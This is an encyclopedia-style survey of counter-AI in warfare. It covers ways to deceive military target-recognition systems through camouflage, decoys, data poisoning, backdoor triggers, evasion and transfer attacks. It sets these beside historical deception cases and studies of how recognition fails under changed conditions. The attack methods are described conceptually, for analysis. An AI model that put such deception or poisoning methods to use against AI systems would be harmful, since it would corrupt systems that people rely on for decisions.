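# Counter-AI: deceiving and defeating military AI systems

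## What counter-AI is and where a recognition system can be deceived

Counter-AI is action meant to make an opponent's artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail, mislead their users or become too costly to use. Armed forces use AI to analyze drone video, satellite pictures, radar and sonar returns and intelligence reports, and to control vehicles. An enemy can interfere with all of these uses. Methods include paint, netting and dummy vehicles, patterns computed to cause errors in a particular program, false radio signals, corrupted training data and the study of captured equipment. Much of counter-AI concerns automatic target recognition (ATR), software that finds and labels military objects in sensor data.

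Breaking Defense (2019) suggested countering the Uran-9, a small Russian robotic tank, with hacking, jamming and deception aimed at its algorithms. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes Chinese troops learning "counter-AI warfare", which involves changing how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and feeding poisoned data to an opponent's computers.

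Writers define counter-AI differently. *Counter-AI Offensive Tools and Techniques* (Payne, Friar and Smedley, 2023), a short study from a US Defense Department information centre, uses the term for protection against AI-driven cyber attack, which is nearly the reverse of attacking an opponent's AI. An essay in The Forge, a website of Australia's Department of Defence, uses it for both attacking an enemy's AI and protecting one's own. For military deception, the narrower sense of action against an opponent's AI is more useful and keeps attack and defence separate.

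Even in that sense, counter-AI overlaps with three older activities. Electronic warfare includes jamming, which drowns a signal in noise, and spoofing, which replaces it with a false one that the receiver accepts. Cyber attack means breaking into computers and networks. Ordinary deception works on what enemy soldiers and commanders believe. Whether an action is counter-AI depends more on its target than on its tool. Stealing a general's email is only a cyber attack, but hacking in to change the labels in a training set is also counter-AI. A camouflage net that hides a truck from a pilot becomes counter-AI when it also defeats recognition software. Bastian (2022), in *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a US Army Cyber Institute briefing, similarly says that the new countermeasures share the goals of the old ones, such as evading detection, but are built specifically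 to defeat AI.

Whether this is a new kind of problem is open to dispute. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, argues that military AI's vulnerabilities do not differ in kind from existing cyber risks, and that only the consequences grow as forces depend more on it. This fits attacks on networks, data stores and power supplies, but fits less well when the attacker never touches a computer. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US standards agency NIST, separate ordinary cyber attacks on the platform that runs an AI system from attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based way the system works. A truck crew with the right paint might manage the second kind of attack without breaking into any computer.

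### A drone looks for a truck

The Hornet, an American strike drone that Ukrainian units use against Russian supply trucks, shows where such attacks can enter. A Ukrainian officer explains in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* that units divide a road into sections and send drones there "in hunting mode", while intelligence staff decide which vehicles and cargoes take priority.

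The chain begins with a sensor, here a camera that turns light from the road into a grid of numbers. According to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*, the drone acquires targets at 300 to 500 metres on average, and Russian reports from early spring 2026 also mention a thermal camera. The truck's signature is how it looks to a given sensor, and it is the part of the chain that the truck's crew can most easily change. Netting breaks up an outline, a tree line blocks the view, smoke covers the road, and a heater inside a dummy imitates an engine. Alhajjar (2022) notes in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for NATO's air power centre, that forces most want AI and robots where the enemy holds or contests the ground, because those areas are the riskiest for soldiers. The enemy also has the most control there over what the sensors will detect.

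A data link carries pictures from the drone to its operator and commands back. An enemy can jam it, imitate it or destroy the relays, and can also send false satellite-navigation signals so that the drone searches the wrong place. The Hornet's designers chose unusual transmission frequencies and added navigation by camera and inertial sensors. Militarnyi reports that the drone can dive on a target by itself from a height of 200 to 300 metres, which makes most jammers mounted on vehicles ineffective. This autonomy makes the drone less vulnerable to jamming, but if it depends on onboard recognition for the last few hundred metres, a vehicle crew that cannot cut the link has more reason to mislead the software.

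That software is a trained model that takes in the picture and outputs a label with a confidence score. An enemy may have corrupted the model long before the flight, or may alter the scene so that the model computes the wrong label. The system then reports only labels whose scores reach a set threshold. The enemy cannot change the threshold on the drone, but can push a truck's score below it or a dummy's score above it.

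The AI, the operator or both then decide whether something is a target. Forces News says the Hornet's onboard AI determines whether a vehicle is a viable target, while the officer in the TWZ article describes using "both the AI tools and also the operator himself". On the Bumblebee, another American drone in Ukrainian service, the AI identifies targets "which the human operator then chooses from", a source close to its maker told Janes (2026). In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

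An operator can catch the software's mistakes, but may also be tired, hurried or too trusting, and after seeing several dummies may begin to dismiss true reports. Experts whom Kunertova consulted ranked humans as the most vulnerable element of military AI, ahead of data, algorithms and computing power. The ranking is based on their judgement rather than measurement, and it covers phishing and loss of skill as well as errors at the screen. Shaza Arif, also writing in The Forge, adds that a human check sacrifices some of the speed that a force bought the AI to gain.

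The last stage is the weapon. The truck can still swerve, as one did in footage that Forces News describes. If the target was a dummy, the attacker has used up a drone on it. The dummy may also affect later models, since Kunertova reports that engineers train new ones on thousands of videos of successful drone attacks. A destroyed dummy labeled "truck" would add a small error to the next model's training data.

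### Training, confidence and the threshold

A recognition model learns what a truck looks like from labelled pictures, not from rules written by hand. Developers collect many pictures, and people mark the trucks, cars, tanks and empty stretches of road in them. The model is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. For each training picture, it computes a score for every label, and a formula called the loss measures how far those scores are from the right answer. One common loss is −log(*p*), where *p* is the score for the correct label. This loss is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. The training program shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many times over all the training pictures. In the networks most often used for images, early layers end up responding to edges and later layers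 to combinations of edges, such as wheels or a cab. Developers then test the model on labelled pictures that they kept out of training.

A model trained to recognize trucks learns statistical regularities that separated trucks from other things in its training pictures. Some may be features a person would call truck-like. Others may be textures or backgrounds that happened to appear with trucks, and training does not favor the truck-like features over these.

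In use, the model scores new pictures with its weights fixed. The arithmetic does not guarantee that a confidence of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance that the object is a truck. Developers can check this by counting how often the model is right when it reports 0.9 on test pictures, but the result holds only while new pictures resemble the test pictures. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, can make confidence an unreliable guide to accuracy even without enemy action.

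The system reports a truck when the score *s* reaches the threshold *t*. A false negative is a real target that the system misses, such as a truck with *s* below *t*. A false positive is a non-target that the system reports as a target, such as a farm trailer with *s* at or above *t*. Raising *t* produces more false negatives and fewer false positives, and lowering it does the opposite. Reducing both errors together requires a better model or better data, which pull the scores of trucks and non-trucks further apart.

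In an invented example, a drone passes 1,000 objects, of which 20 are military trucks. With the threshold at 0.9, it reports 12 of the trucks and 5 other objects. At 0.5, it reports 18 trucks but also 49 other objects, so nearly three in four reports are wrong. The better setting depends on the consequences of missing a truck, the cost of a wasted drone, and who might be in a farm trailer mistaken for a truck.

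### Hiding the real and showing the false

Scholars of deception developed a matching pair of ideas without machines in mind. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) summarises the work of Barton Whaley, who drew on examples from war and stage magic and held that every deception combines hiding what is real with showing what is false. A deceiver can hide something by masking it (keeping it out of view), repackaging it (making it look like something else) or dazzling (confusing the observer about it). The ways to show something false are mimicking a real thing, inventing a new one, and decoying, which draws attention elsewhere.

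Deceiving a recognition system can involve hiding a real object to cause a false negative or showing a false one to cause a false positive. A net over a truck lowers the score the system assigns to the truck. A decoy is an object or emitter that imitates the signature of something valuable, so the system gives it a high score. Disguising a truck as a bus can do both, because the system misses the truck and reports a bus that isn't there.

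The two aims also reinforce each other, because countering them requires moving the threshold in opposite directions. Suppose the truck crews in the example put up nets and set out 30 dummies.

| Situation | Threshold | Trucks reported (of 20) | False reports | Share of reports that are trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 0.9 | 12 | 5 | 71% |
| No deception | 0.5 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Nets and 30 dummies | 0.9 | 4 | 25 | 14% |
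| Nets and 30 dummies | 0.5 | 12 | 76 | 14% |

The drone's owner can recover the lost trucks by lowering the threshold, but then has to sort through 88 reports to find 12 trucks. That may be too much work for the system to be worth using, even though the enemy has not defeated the model outright.

The National Research Council also describes Daniel and Herbig's distinction between deception that increases ambiguity, by confusing the target, and deception that decreases it, by making one wrong answer attractive. Clutter that leaves many scores near the threshold increases ambiguity, while a single dummy that scores 0.98 decreases it. The dummy may be more dangerous where no person checks the report.

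### When the attacker acts, and with what knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage at which they occur. During training, an attacker who controls some of the data, the labels, the code or the model's weights can make the finished model unreliable. Corrupting the training data is called data poisoning. During use, the model is fixed and the attacker changes its inputs, which is called evasion. Nets, dummies and computed patterns are all forms of evasion. A backdoor is a hidden fault planted in a model and set off by a chosen trigger, perhaps a symbol on a truck's roof. It spans both stages, because someone must tamper with the model beforehand and someone must later show it the trigger. Evasion requires the least of a force in the field. Poisoning requires access to a supplier or a data store months earlier, but if it succeeds, it could affect every drone that carries the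 model.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Researchers study these attacks mainly to learn how a system performs in the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. Many black-box methods submit altered inputs and observe the model's outputs, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is easily feasible against an online service, but a truck crew cannot run such tests on a drone overhead unless its army has captured a similar one. Bastian therefore uses the term "hidden box" for cases where the attacker can only guess at the model from the other side's habits.

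An attacker who has to guess can still succeed, because an attack computed for one model or setting can also work on another. This is called transfer. Bastian describes a test with two face-matching models of different design, trained on separate parts of one photograph collection. The testers computed altered images against one model and fed them to the other. Across 100,000 image pairs, the second model's performance fell substantially. But both models had learned from the same collection, and an army cannot count on its stand-in being that similar to an enemy's secret model.

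### Three levels of evidence

Bastian's result is a digital test, the first of three levels of evidence about counter-AI. In a digital test, researchers alter image files or other data and feed them directly to a model. They can repeat the test thousands of times and measure the errors exactly, but the test leaves out the effects of cameras, weather and distance.

An outdoor test puts a real object in front of a real sensor. Printed colours differ from the computed ones, and the pattern has to work at different distances, at different angles and in different light. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which black and white stickers on road signs misled a sign classifier under varied physical conditions. They add that software that must first find an object in a scene is harder to fool than software that only labels a picture, because the attack has to work at many positions and scales.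 A drone looking for a truck also has to find it first, so an attack's success against a road sign at street distance is weak evidence that one would work on a truck seen from 400 metres.

Combat is the third level and the hardest to document. To show that deception beat an AI system in war, an observer needs to know that the system was running, that the software and not the operator made the error, and that the deception caused that error. Video of a Hornet striking a dummy truck would not establish any of this on its own, because both the AI and a person take part in choosing targets.

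Civilian cases suggest that real attackers may use simpler methods than researchers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. The researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which are inputs made to get a wrong answer. The fraudsters had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any elaborate computation.

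## Camouflage, decoys and false signals from the world wars to Kosovo

Until late in the twentieth century, people interpreted the images and signals from almost every military sensor. A deceiver could make the sensor deliver a false picture, or could mislead the person interpreting an accurate one. A trick that relied on a person's expectations may have no effect on software.

### Dazzle paint

In 1917 the British began painting merchant ships, troopships and escorts in bold, high-contrast shapes, a style called dazzle. Since no paint could reliably hide a ship at sea, the painters tried to make the submarine officer at the periscope misjudge the ship's course, speed or type and so aim the torpedo at the wrong place.

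An officer who misjudges a ship's course also misjudges how fast it crosses the line of sight. A ship with speed *v* on a course at angle *θ* to that line crosses it at *v* sin *θ*. In a simplified example, a 100-metre ship sails at 10 metres a second at an angle of 45°, and the officer judges the angle to be 35°. The ship crosses at 7.1 metres a second but the officer's estimate is 5.7, so after a torpedo run of 45 seconds the aim is off by about 60 metres. Seen from the submarine, the ship extends only 35 metres either side of its middle, so the torpedo misses. If the ship were sailing at half the speed, the aim would be off by 30 metres and the torpedo would hit.

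In 1919 Leo Blodgett, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested how far paint could mislead observers about a ship's course. The observers looked through a periscope at painted model ships and set a dial to the course they saw. He reported errors of up to about 60°. Meese and Strong (2025), in *Blodgett's (1919) "Ship camouflage" 105 years on*, reanalysed his data and attributed only about 7° to the paint. A larger error, of 19° to 23°, came from a tendency to see any ship, painted or not, as sailing closer to parallel with the horizon than it was.

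In *Dazzle camouflage*, Lovell, Sharman and Meese (2024) found the same two effects when 16 people judged the course of a computer model of the liner *Mauretania*. A pattern of circles that the researchers designed twisted the apparent course by about 10°. The twist and the horizon bias added together on some courses and opposed each other on others, so dazzle could make an officer's estimate more accurate. Simulated torpedo attacks suggested that the paint might have protected only fast ships, and only from officers with little horizon bias.

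Wartime losses do not settle whether dazzle worked. Lovell and colleagues report that the enemy hit 1,523 Allied ships in 1916, 3,725 in 1917 and 1,649 in 1918, but submarine activity tripled in 1917 and convoys began in the middle of that year. After the war, the British found no clear evidence that dazzle had ever confused the enemy. The Americans reported losing only 1 per cent of their painted ships, but did not compare them with unpainted ones. Both experiments measured human errors of perspective, so they are weak evidence about the striped Russian trucks of 2026 that *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes.

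### Decoy fires, foil and dummy armies

After German bombers devastated Coventry in November 1940, the British prepared sites in open country near threatened towns, where they could light large fires once the first bombs had fallen. Bomber crews who arrived later expected to find their target burning, and a fire in roughly the right place matched that expectation. The decoys drew many bombs, but counting the craters around a decoy cannot show how many crews mistook the fire for the town and how many simply missed the town.

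Deceivers could fool radar directly. On the night of 24 July 1943, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped bundles of foil-backed paper strips, code-named Window. A strip reflects radio waves most strongly when its length is about half their wavelength. The German Würzburg radars, which directed guns and night fighters, worked at about 560 megahertz, a wavelength of 54 centimetres, so the British cut the strips to about 27 centimetres. Each bundle spread into a cloud that returned an echo much like a bomber's. German operators soon realized that most of the echoes were false, but this did not help them pick out the real ones. The British lost 12 of 791 aircraft, a far lower rate than on earlier raids on the city.

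Both sides had known about foil for more than a year but had held it back, each fearing that the other would copy it. After the British used it, the Germans adapted their tactics within weeks and their equipment within months. German fighter pilots began to search for bombers by eye over burning cities, and ground controllers broadcast a running commentary on where the mass of bombers was heading. Engineers modified radars to distinguish fast-moving aircraft from drifting foil. By early 1944 many night fighters carried a new radar with a wavelength of more than three metres, which the short strips hardly affected. The British cut longer strips after a German crew landed one of these fighters in England by mistake that July. German bombers had been dropping their own foil since late 1943.

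A later American trick in Vietnam had to fool both the radar and its operators. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989), F-4 fighters used electronic disguises to look like slower F-105s on a standard bombing run. The false signature misled the radar, and the operators had no reason to question what they saw because the routine was familiar.

The dummy armies of 1944 mainly deceived people. The Allies could not hide the nearly two million troops gathering in southern England, but they could mislead the Germans about where those troops would land. An essay on deception under modern surveillance from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how Operation Fortitude South made Calais look like the target. Planners built false headquarters and set out dummy equipment for German aircraft to photograph. Real and invented units exchanged radio messages, with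 traffic rising as it would before an invasion. Double agents supplied details of units that did not exist, and the Allies put General George Patton, whom the Germans expected to lead the main attack, in command of the invented army group. After the Normandy landings, German commanders kept reserves near Calais because they expected a second invasion there.

Most of the cameras and radio receivers in this case correctly recorded real objects and transmissions, but German intelligence drew the wrong conclusion from them. German reconnaissance aircraft seldom managed to fly over England in 1944, so the dummy equipment probably mattered less than the agents. The Allies could also check whether the deception was working, because they were reading German coded messages and knew that Hitler already expected the invasion at Calais.

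### Igloo White

Igloo White, a US Air Force system that became operational in late 1967, is the closest precedent for deceiving an automated recognition system. It was meant to find trucks carrying supplies through Laos on the Ho Chi Minh trail. Large American ground forces could not enter neutral Laos. Darkness, jungle and bad weather hid the trucks from aircraft, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*.

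Aircraft dropped most of the roughly 20,000 sensors in strings of five or six. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes the main types as microphones that hung in trees or stuck in the ground, and seismic sensors that detected vibrations from vehicles and footsteps. Another type reacted to chemicals in sweat and urine. Aircraft circling overhead relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where two IBM computers matched each one to a stored sensor position. Analysts used the order in which a string's sensors went off to work out a convoy's speed and direction and predict where it would be. Strike aircraft could arrive within five minutes. They bombed a zone rather than a point because nobody had seen the trucks.

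The system produced false positives even without enemy deception. Wind, thunder, rain, earth tremors and animals, especially frogs, set off the seismic sensors. One remedy was sensor fusion, which combines evidence from several sensors into one judgement. In one trial, the Air Force added engine detectors to existing strings of sensors, and about 80 per cent of the new detectors' activations matched those of the older sensors.

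The North Vietnamese destroyed some sensors and tried to trigger others. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they drove animals up the trail and hung buckets of urine in trees. Both methods copied only what a sensor measured. A person would not have mistaken a bucket of urine for soldiers, but a chemical sensor had no other evidence to distinguish them. Deception of this kind was harder with the microphones because the relay crews could listen to them. On one recording, a North Vietnamese work party chops down a tree to get at a sensor.

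The magazine gives no figure for how many false alarms the North Vietnamese caused or how many bombs fell on empty jungle. The real damage is also disputed. The Air Force reported 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. Senate staff noted that the last figure exceeded the US embassy's estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam, and the intelligence agencies discounted pilots' claims by 75 per cent. Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, later found that the claims roughly matched North Vietnam's truck imports, which makes them possible but does not confirm them. None of these totals separates trucks that the sensors found from trucks that aircrews found themselves.

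Avoiding the sensors may have worked better than triggering them. The North Vietnamese built one or two miles of new road a day even at the height of the bombing, and the Americans had not put sensors on every route. In 1972 tanks reached South Vietnam after travelling the whole trail undetected.

### Counting the wrecks in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force its troops and police out of Kosovo. The Yugoslav army hid vehicles under trees and in villages and put out decoys. Dejevsky (2000), in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed, says US air force*, mentions a fake bridge made of plastic sheeting and fake guns made of logs on lorry wheels. In an account published by NDU Press (2019), a NATO pilot describes seeing more decoys as the war went on. There was a public dispute over how many vehicles NATO had hit, with four main sets of figures.

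| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO assessment, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

Much of the gap comes from counting different things. Newsweek drew on a draft report by a NATO team that searched Kosovo in July 1999 for what was left on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) notes that some of the strikes were by then three months old. The team found 14 wrecked tanks and 12 wrecked self-propelled guns, but Newsweek's figure includes only the tanks. NATO's figure of 93 covers vehicles "successfully struck", which a British minister explained as meaning destroyed or damaged, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 25 May 2000 vol 350 c612W* (2000).

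According to *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999), NATO's analysts counted 93 hits on tanks and self-propelled guns after checking 181 pilot reports. The survey team had found wrecks for 26 of these hits. Other evidence, including cockpit video, reconnaissance pictures, intelligence reports and forward air controllers' accounts, supported the other 67. Of the remaining reports, 19 were duplicates, 9 were hits on decoys and 60 could not be confirmed or ruled out.

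One source besides the pilot's report was enough to validate a strike, and 55 per cent of validated strikes had only one. John Barry of Newsweek, writing in Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000), said that in just over four in ten of those cases the source was a flash recorded by a satellite. A flash shows that a bomb exploded, but seldom what it hit. Barry added that the survey team had found no debris in the craters and no marks from dragged vehicles. Stephen Aubin, replying for the magazine, said that the second source in these cases was strong enough to remove all doubt, and that NATO had video of transporters carrying damaged equipment away. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), by a former Air Force consultant, defends the count and says Yugoslavia had about a hundred transporters. Barry said the army had no heavy lifting gear in Kosovo.

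Evidence from outside NATO is also incomplete. Fisk (1999), in *Liberation Of Kosovo*, reported that NATO officers logged 250 undamaged tanks leaving in the first stage of the withdrawal, though nobody seems to have kept a full count. Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations show its tanks falling by only nine over the year, from 1,025 to 1,016. The survey team found 14 wrecked tanks, so the declarations cannot be a complete record of losses either. The 26 wrecks are a firm minimum for tanks and self-propelled guns destroyed. The figure of 93 may be right for vehicles hit, but it depends on evidence that outsiders have not seen, and the number destroyed was probably much nearer to 26.

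It is uncertain how much decoys contributed to this. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes, but analysts could count a decoy only if they recognized it as one. Cloud, woods, villages and the rule that pilots must positively identify a target protected real vehicles, and hiding probably saved more of them than decoys did. The Yugoslav army could hide without giving up much, because it faced no strong ground attack and so had little need to mass in the open.

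### Deception theory and the human mind

Barton Whaley divided deception into hiding the real and showing the false. In *Stratagem* (1969), he compared well over a hundred twentieth-century battles and found that attackers who used deception usually achieved surprise, and that surprise tended to bring larger gains with lower losses. Deception may not explain all of these results, because a commander with good intelligence and time to plan is more likely to attempt it and also more likely to win without it. Failed deceptions also leave fewer records.

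Only a mind with expectations can be surprised, and it can be misled without any false sensor reading. In one of Whaley's examples, a German force of 20,000 attacked Liège in 1914 with brigades drawn from five different corps. Belgian officers learned from prisoners which corps the brigades belonged to, wrongly concluded that all five corps were present, some 150,000 men, and withdrew their infantry screen.

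Deception that creates ambiguity depends less on psychology. AKBAN's *Weekend quote* reproduces the arithmetic from a 1980 CIA paper on deception. If a defender can guard only one of *n* equally likely places, an attacker has a 1 − 1/*n* chance of striking an undefended one, which is one half for two places and two thirds for three. This holds whether a general or a program assigns the defences, as long as resources are limited and every threat is credible. Window had a similar effect on radar operators, who had too many echoes to check and too few fighters to send.

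Convincing an opponent of one particular false belief is harder. Operation Fortitude depended on the Germans combining many clues into an account of Allied intentions. A model that labels single images does not form such an account, but a commander or planning program may form a false one from its reports.

Magruder's principle, named after a Confederate general, is the idea most closely tied to human psychology. It holds that strengthening an opponent's existing belief is easier than changing it. Fortitude applied it by presenting Calais as the invasion site, which German commanders already expected. A recognition model with fixed weights classifies each new image without regard to its earlier conclusions. The closest thing it has to a prior belief is whatever its training data made likely, so a deceiver would need to know what was in that data rather than what the enemy's generals fear.

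Tracking systems are more like human observers, because they predict where an object will be next and may reject a reading that is too far from the prediction. Electronic warfare crews have long exploited this in radars that lock on to an aircraft. The crews send back a false echo on top of the real one, make it stronger than the real one, and then gradually shift it away, so that each new reading is close enough to the last for the radar to accept.

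## Why automatic target recognition fails in unfamiliar conditions

Distribution shift is a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The mismatch can be in *p*(*y*), how common each kind of object *y* is, or in *p*(*x* | *y*), how likely an object of that kind is to produce the picture *x*. Snow, smoke, battle damage or a new viewing angle changes *p*(*x* | *y*) because a tank then looks different to the sensor. If tanks become rarer among the vehicles on a road, *p*(*y*) changes. A new type of object is a more extreme case because the model has no label for it.

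Several conditions often change at once. An army that moves from a desert to a northern forest meets new ground, new weather and unfamiliar civilian trucks. Large, representative sets of military images are often too expensive or impossible to collect, according to *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review from Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes. Smaller training sets cover fewer conditions.

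### Wrong and confident at once

Many models convert raw scores into confidences with a formula called softmax. If label *i* has the raw score *z*ᵢ, its confidence is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*) over all the labels. If a model gives a picture raw scores of 4 for truck, 1 for car and 0 for tank, its confidence in truck is 94 per cent. An unfamiliar object with raw scores of −6, −9 and −10 also comes out as a truck at 94 per cent, because only the differences between the scores matter. The confidences must add up to 100 per cent across the model's labels, so high confidence means only that one label fits better than the others. Some detectors have an extra label for "none of these", but developers train that label on the same limited data.

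An experimental US Air Force targeting program reported high confidence even though it was usually wrong. Major General Daniel Simpson described it in December 2021, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and was right about 25 per cent of the time while reporting 90 per cent confidence. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test does not show which change caused the errors. Military Times still quoted the figures in 2026, but they describe one experimental program from 2021, not the systems now in service.

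### When targets are rare

A change in frequency can make a detector's reports unreliable even if every object looks exactly as it did in training. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of tanks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other objects. If *p* is the share of tanks among all the objects it passes, the share of its alarms that are right is

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)).

| Tanks among objects | Tanks found per 10,000 objects | False alarms per 10,000 objects | Share of alarms that are right |
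|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. A developer who tests it on pictures half of which show tanks would find its alarms almost always right, while a drone crew searching a quiet sector would find eleven in twelve wrong. For half the alarms to be right when 1 object in 1,000 is a tank, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.09 per cent of other objects.

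### The MSTAR radar pictures

Researchers have studied how changes in appearance affect recognition most thoroughly with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from echoes collected as the sensor moves. MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, has been their main benchmark since US military research agencies released it in the late 1990s. In the standard test, a model trains on images taken with the radar looking down at 17° below the horizontal and is then scored on images taken at 15°. Modern networks identify about 99 per cent of the test images correctly.

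The training and test images show the vehicles from nearly the same angle and on nearly the same ground. To measure how much the ground contributes to recognition, Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out different parts of the images. With the vehicle visible and most of its surroundings blanked out, the network scored 98.5 per cent. With the middle of every training and test image blanked out, leaving only a thin frame of terrain, it still named the missing vehicle correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Researchers had noticed by 2005 that networks could use the background as a shortcut.

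Shaya then used ATRNet-STAR, a newer set with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. A network trained on images from two simple scenes scored 97 per cent on other images from those scenes and 23 per cent on images from three cluttered ones. Hiding most of the background raised the score on the cluttered scenes to 31 per cent, which suggests that terrain explains only a small part of the fall. Its effect may be larger than this, because the visible square was larger than most of the vehicles and still included some ground.

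Accuracy also falls when a target is seen from an unfamiliar depression angle. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 per cent at that angle. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15° from the test angle, 39 per cent when it was 30° away and 26 per cent when it was 45° away. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help. Shadows may be part of the cause. A vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a radar shadow about 9 metres long at a depression angle of 15° and 2.5 metres long at 45°. But shadows cannot be the whole explanation, because their length changes most at shallow angles and Shaya's networks had most trouble at the steepest one.

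*Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes harder MSTAR tests, which use steeper angles or different versions of the same vehicle. A version may have extra fuel drums or armour. A model can learn to ignore these additions only if its training images show the vehicle with and without them.

Shaya's last experiment comes close to the problem of new object types. Thirty of the 40 vehicle types had training images at the test angle, while the other ten had them only at an angle 45° away. The network recognized those ten 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when no type had training images at the test angle. It labelled nine in ten of their images as one of the other thirty types. Apparently it was using the look of the angle as a clue to the label. An operator would have little warning, because the network did fairly well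 at that angle on the thirty types that had training images there.

### Project Maven outside the desert

The best-documented military case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Its first algorithms went to Somalia. In the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the project, recalls that the algorithms processed video frame by frame, so the labels flickered on and off. The algorithms also flagged nearly everything, and the analysts soon stopped using them. After adjustments, one algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed.

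Much of the early training video came from the Middle East. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, the algorithms failed to recognize objects in snow and could not tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off. Detection scores there fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The scores recovered after the Americans collected new satellite images of Russian tanks and had the suppliers retrain the algorithms, which took time.

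Figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 fit this account. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time and only 30 per cent in snow, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. The figures don't include false-alarm rates, so nobody outside the project can work out what share of Maven's reports were right.

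These results are historical, and Maven has since spread to every US combatant command. Its newer difficulties are at sea. In 2023 the project began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and an algorithm trained on them recognized a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Yet Manson reports that accuracy is still below what anyone would want, and that a drop of spray on a drone boat's only lens can interrupt tracking. People also have less time to catch mistakes. GZERO Media (2026) cites Manson's finding that language models raised the system's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, while the ability to cross-check them is eroding.

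### Larger models

Vision-language models learn from very large collections of pictures paired with text. A user can ask one to find "a tank" without first collecting pictures of tanks, which is attractive where military data are scarce. Because the training pictures are far more varied, fewer conditions should be unfamiliar to these models.

Tests at the Dutch research institute TNO partly support this. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) gave several such models pictures of 18 types of military vehicle and covered more and more of each picture. In one family, the smallest model identified the vehicle in 70.5 per cent of the uncovered pictures and the largest in 88.5 per cent. The largest also kept more of its accuracy as more of the picture was covered. Training also mattered, since a model with 320 million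 weights held up about as well as one from another family with nearly six times as many.

Scattered obstructions reduced accuracy more than solid ones. When wide bars covered about 80 per cent of the picture, the 320-million-weight model's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points, but when simulated rain covered the same area, it fell by 60. The bars left whole sections of the vehicle visible, while the rain left only fragments. Further training on military pictures helped if it adjusted the whole model. When it adjusted only the last layer, accuracy rose from 56 to 84 per cent on clear pictures but fell below the original model's once simulated snow covered 30 per cent of the picture.

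*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 320-million-weight model on real footage, using 289 vehicle pictures cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. The model had to identify only broad types, such as military truck or self-propelled artillery. It was right 81 per cent of the time on one video, 88 per cent on another and 45 per cent on the third. Because the videos were public, some of them may have been in the model's training data, which would inflate the results.

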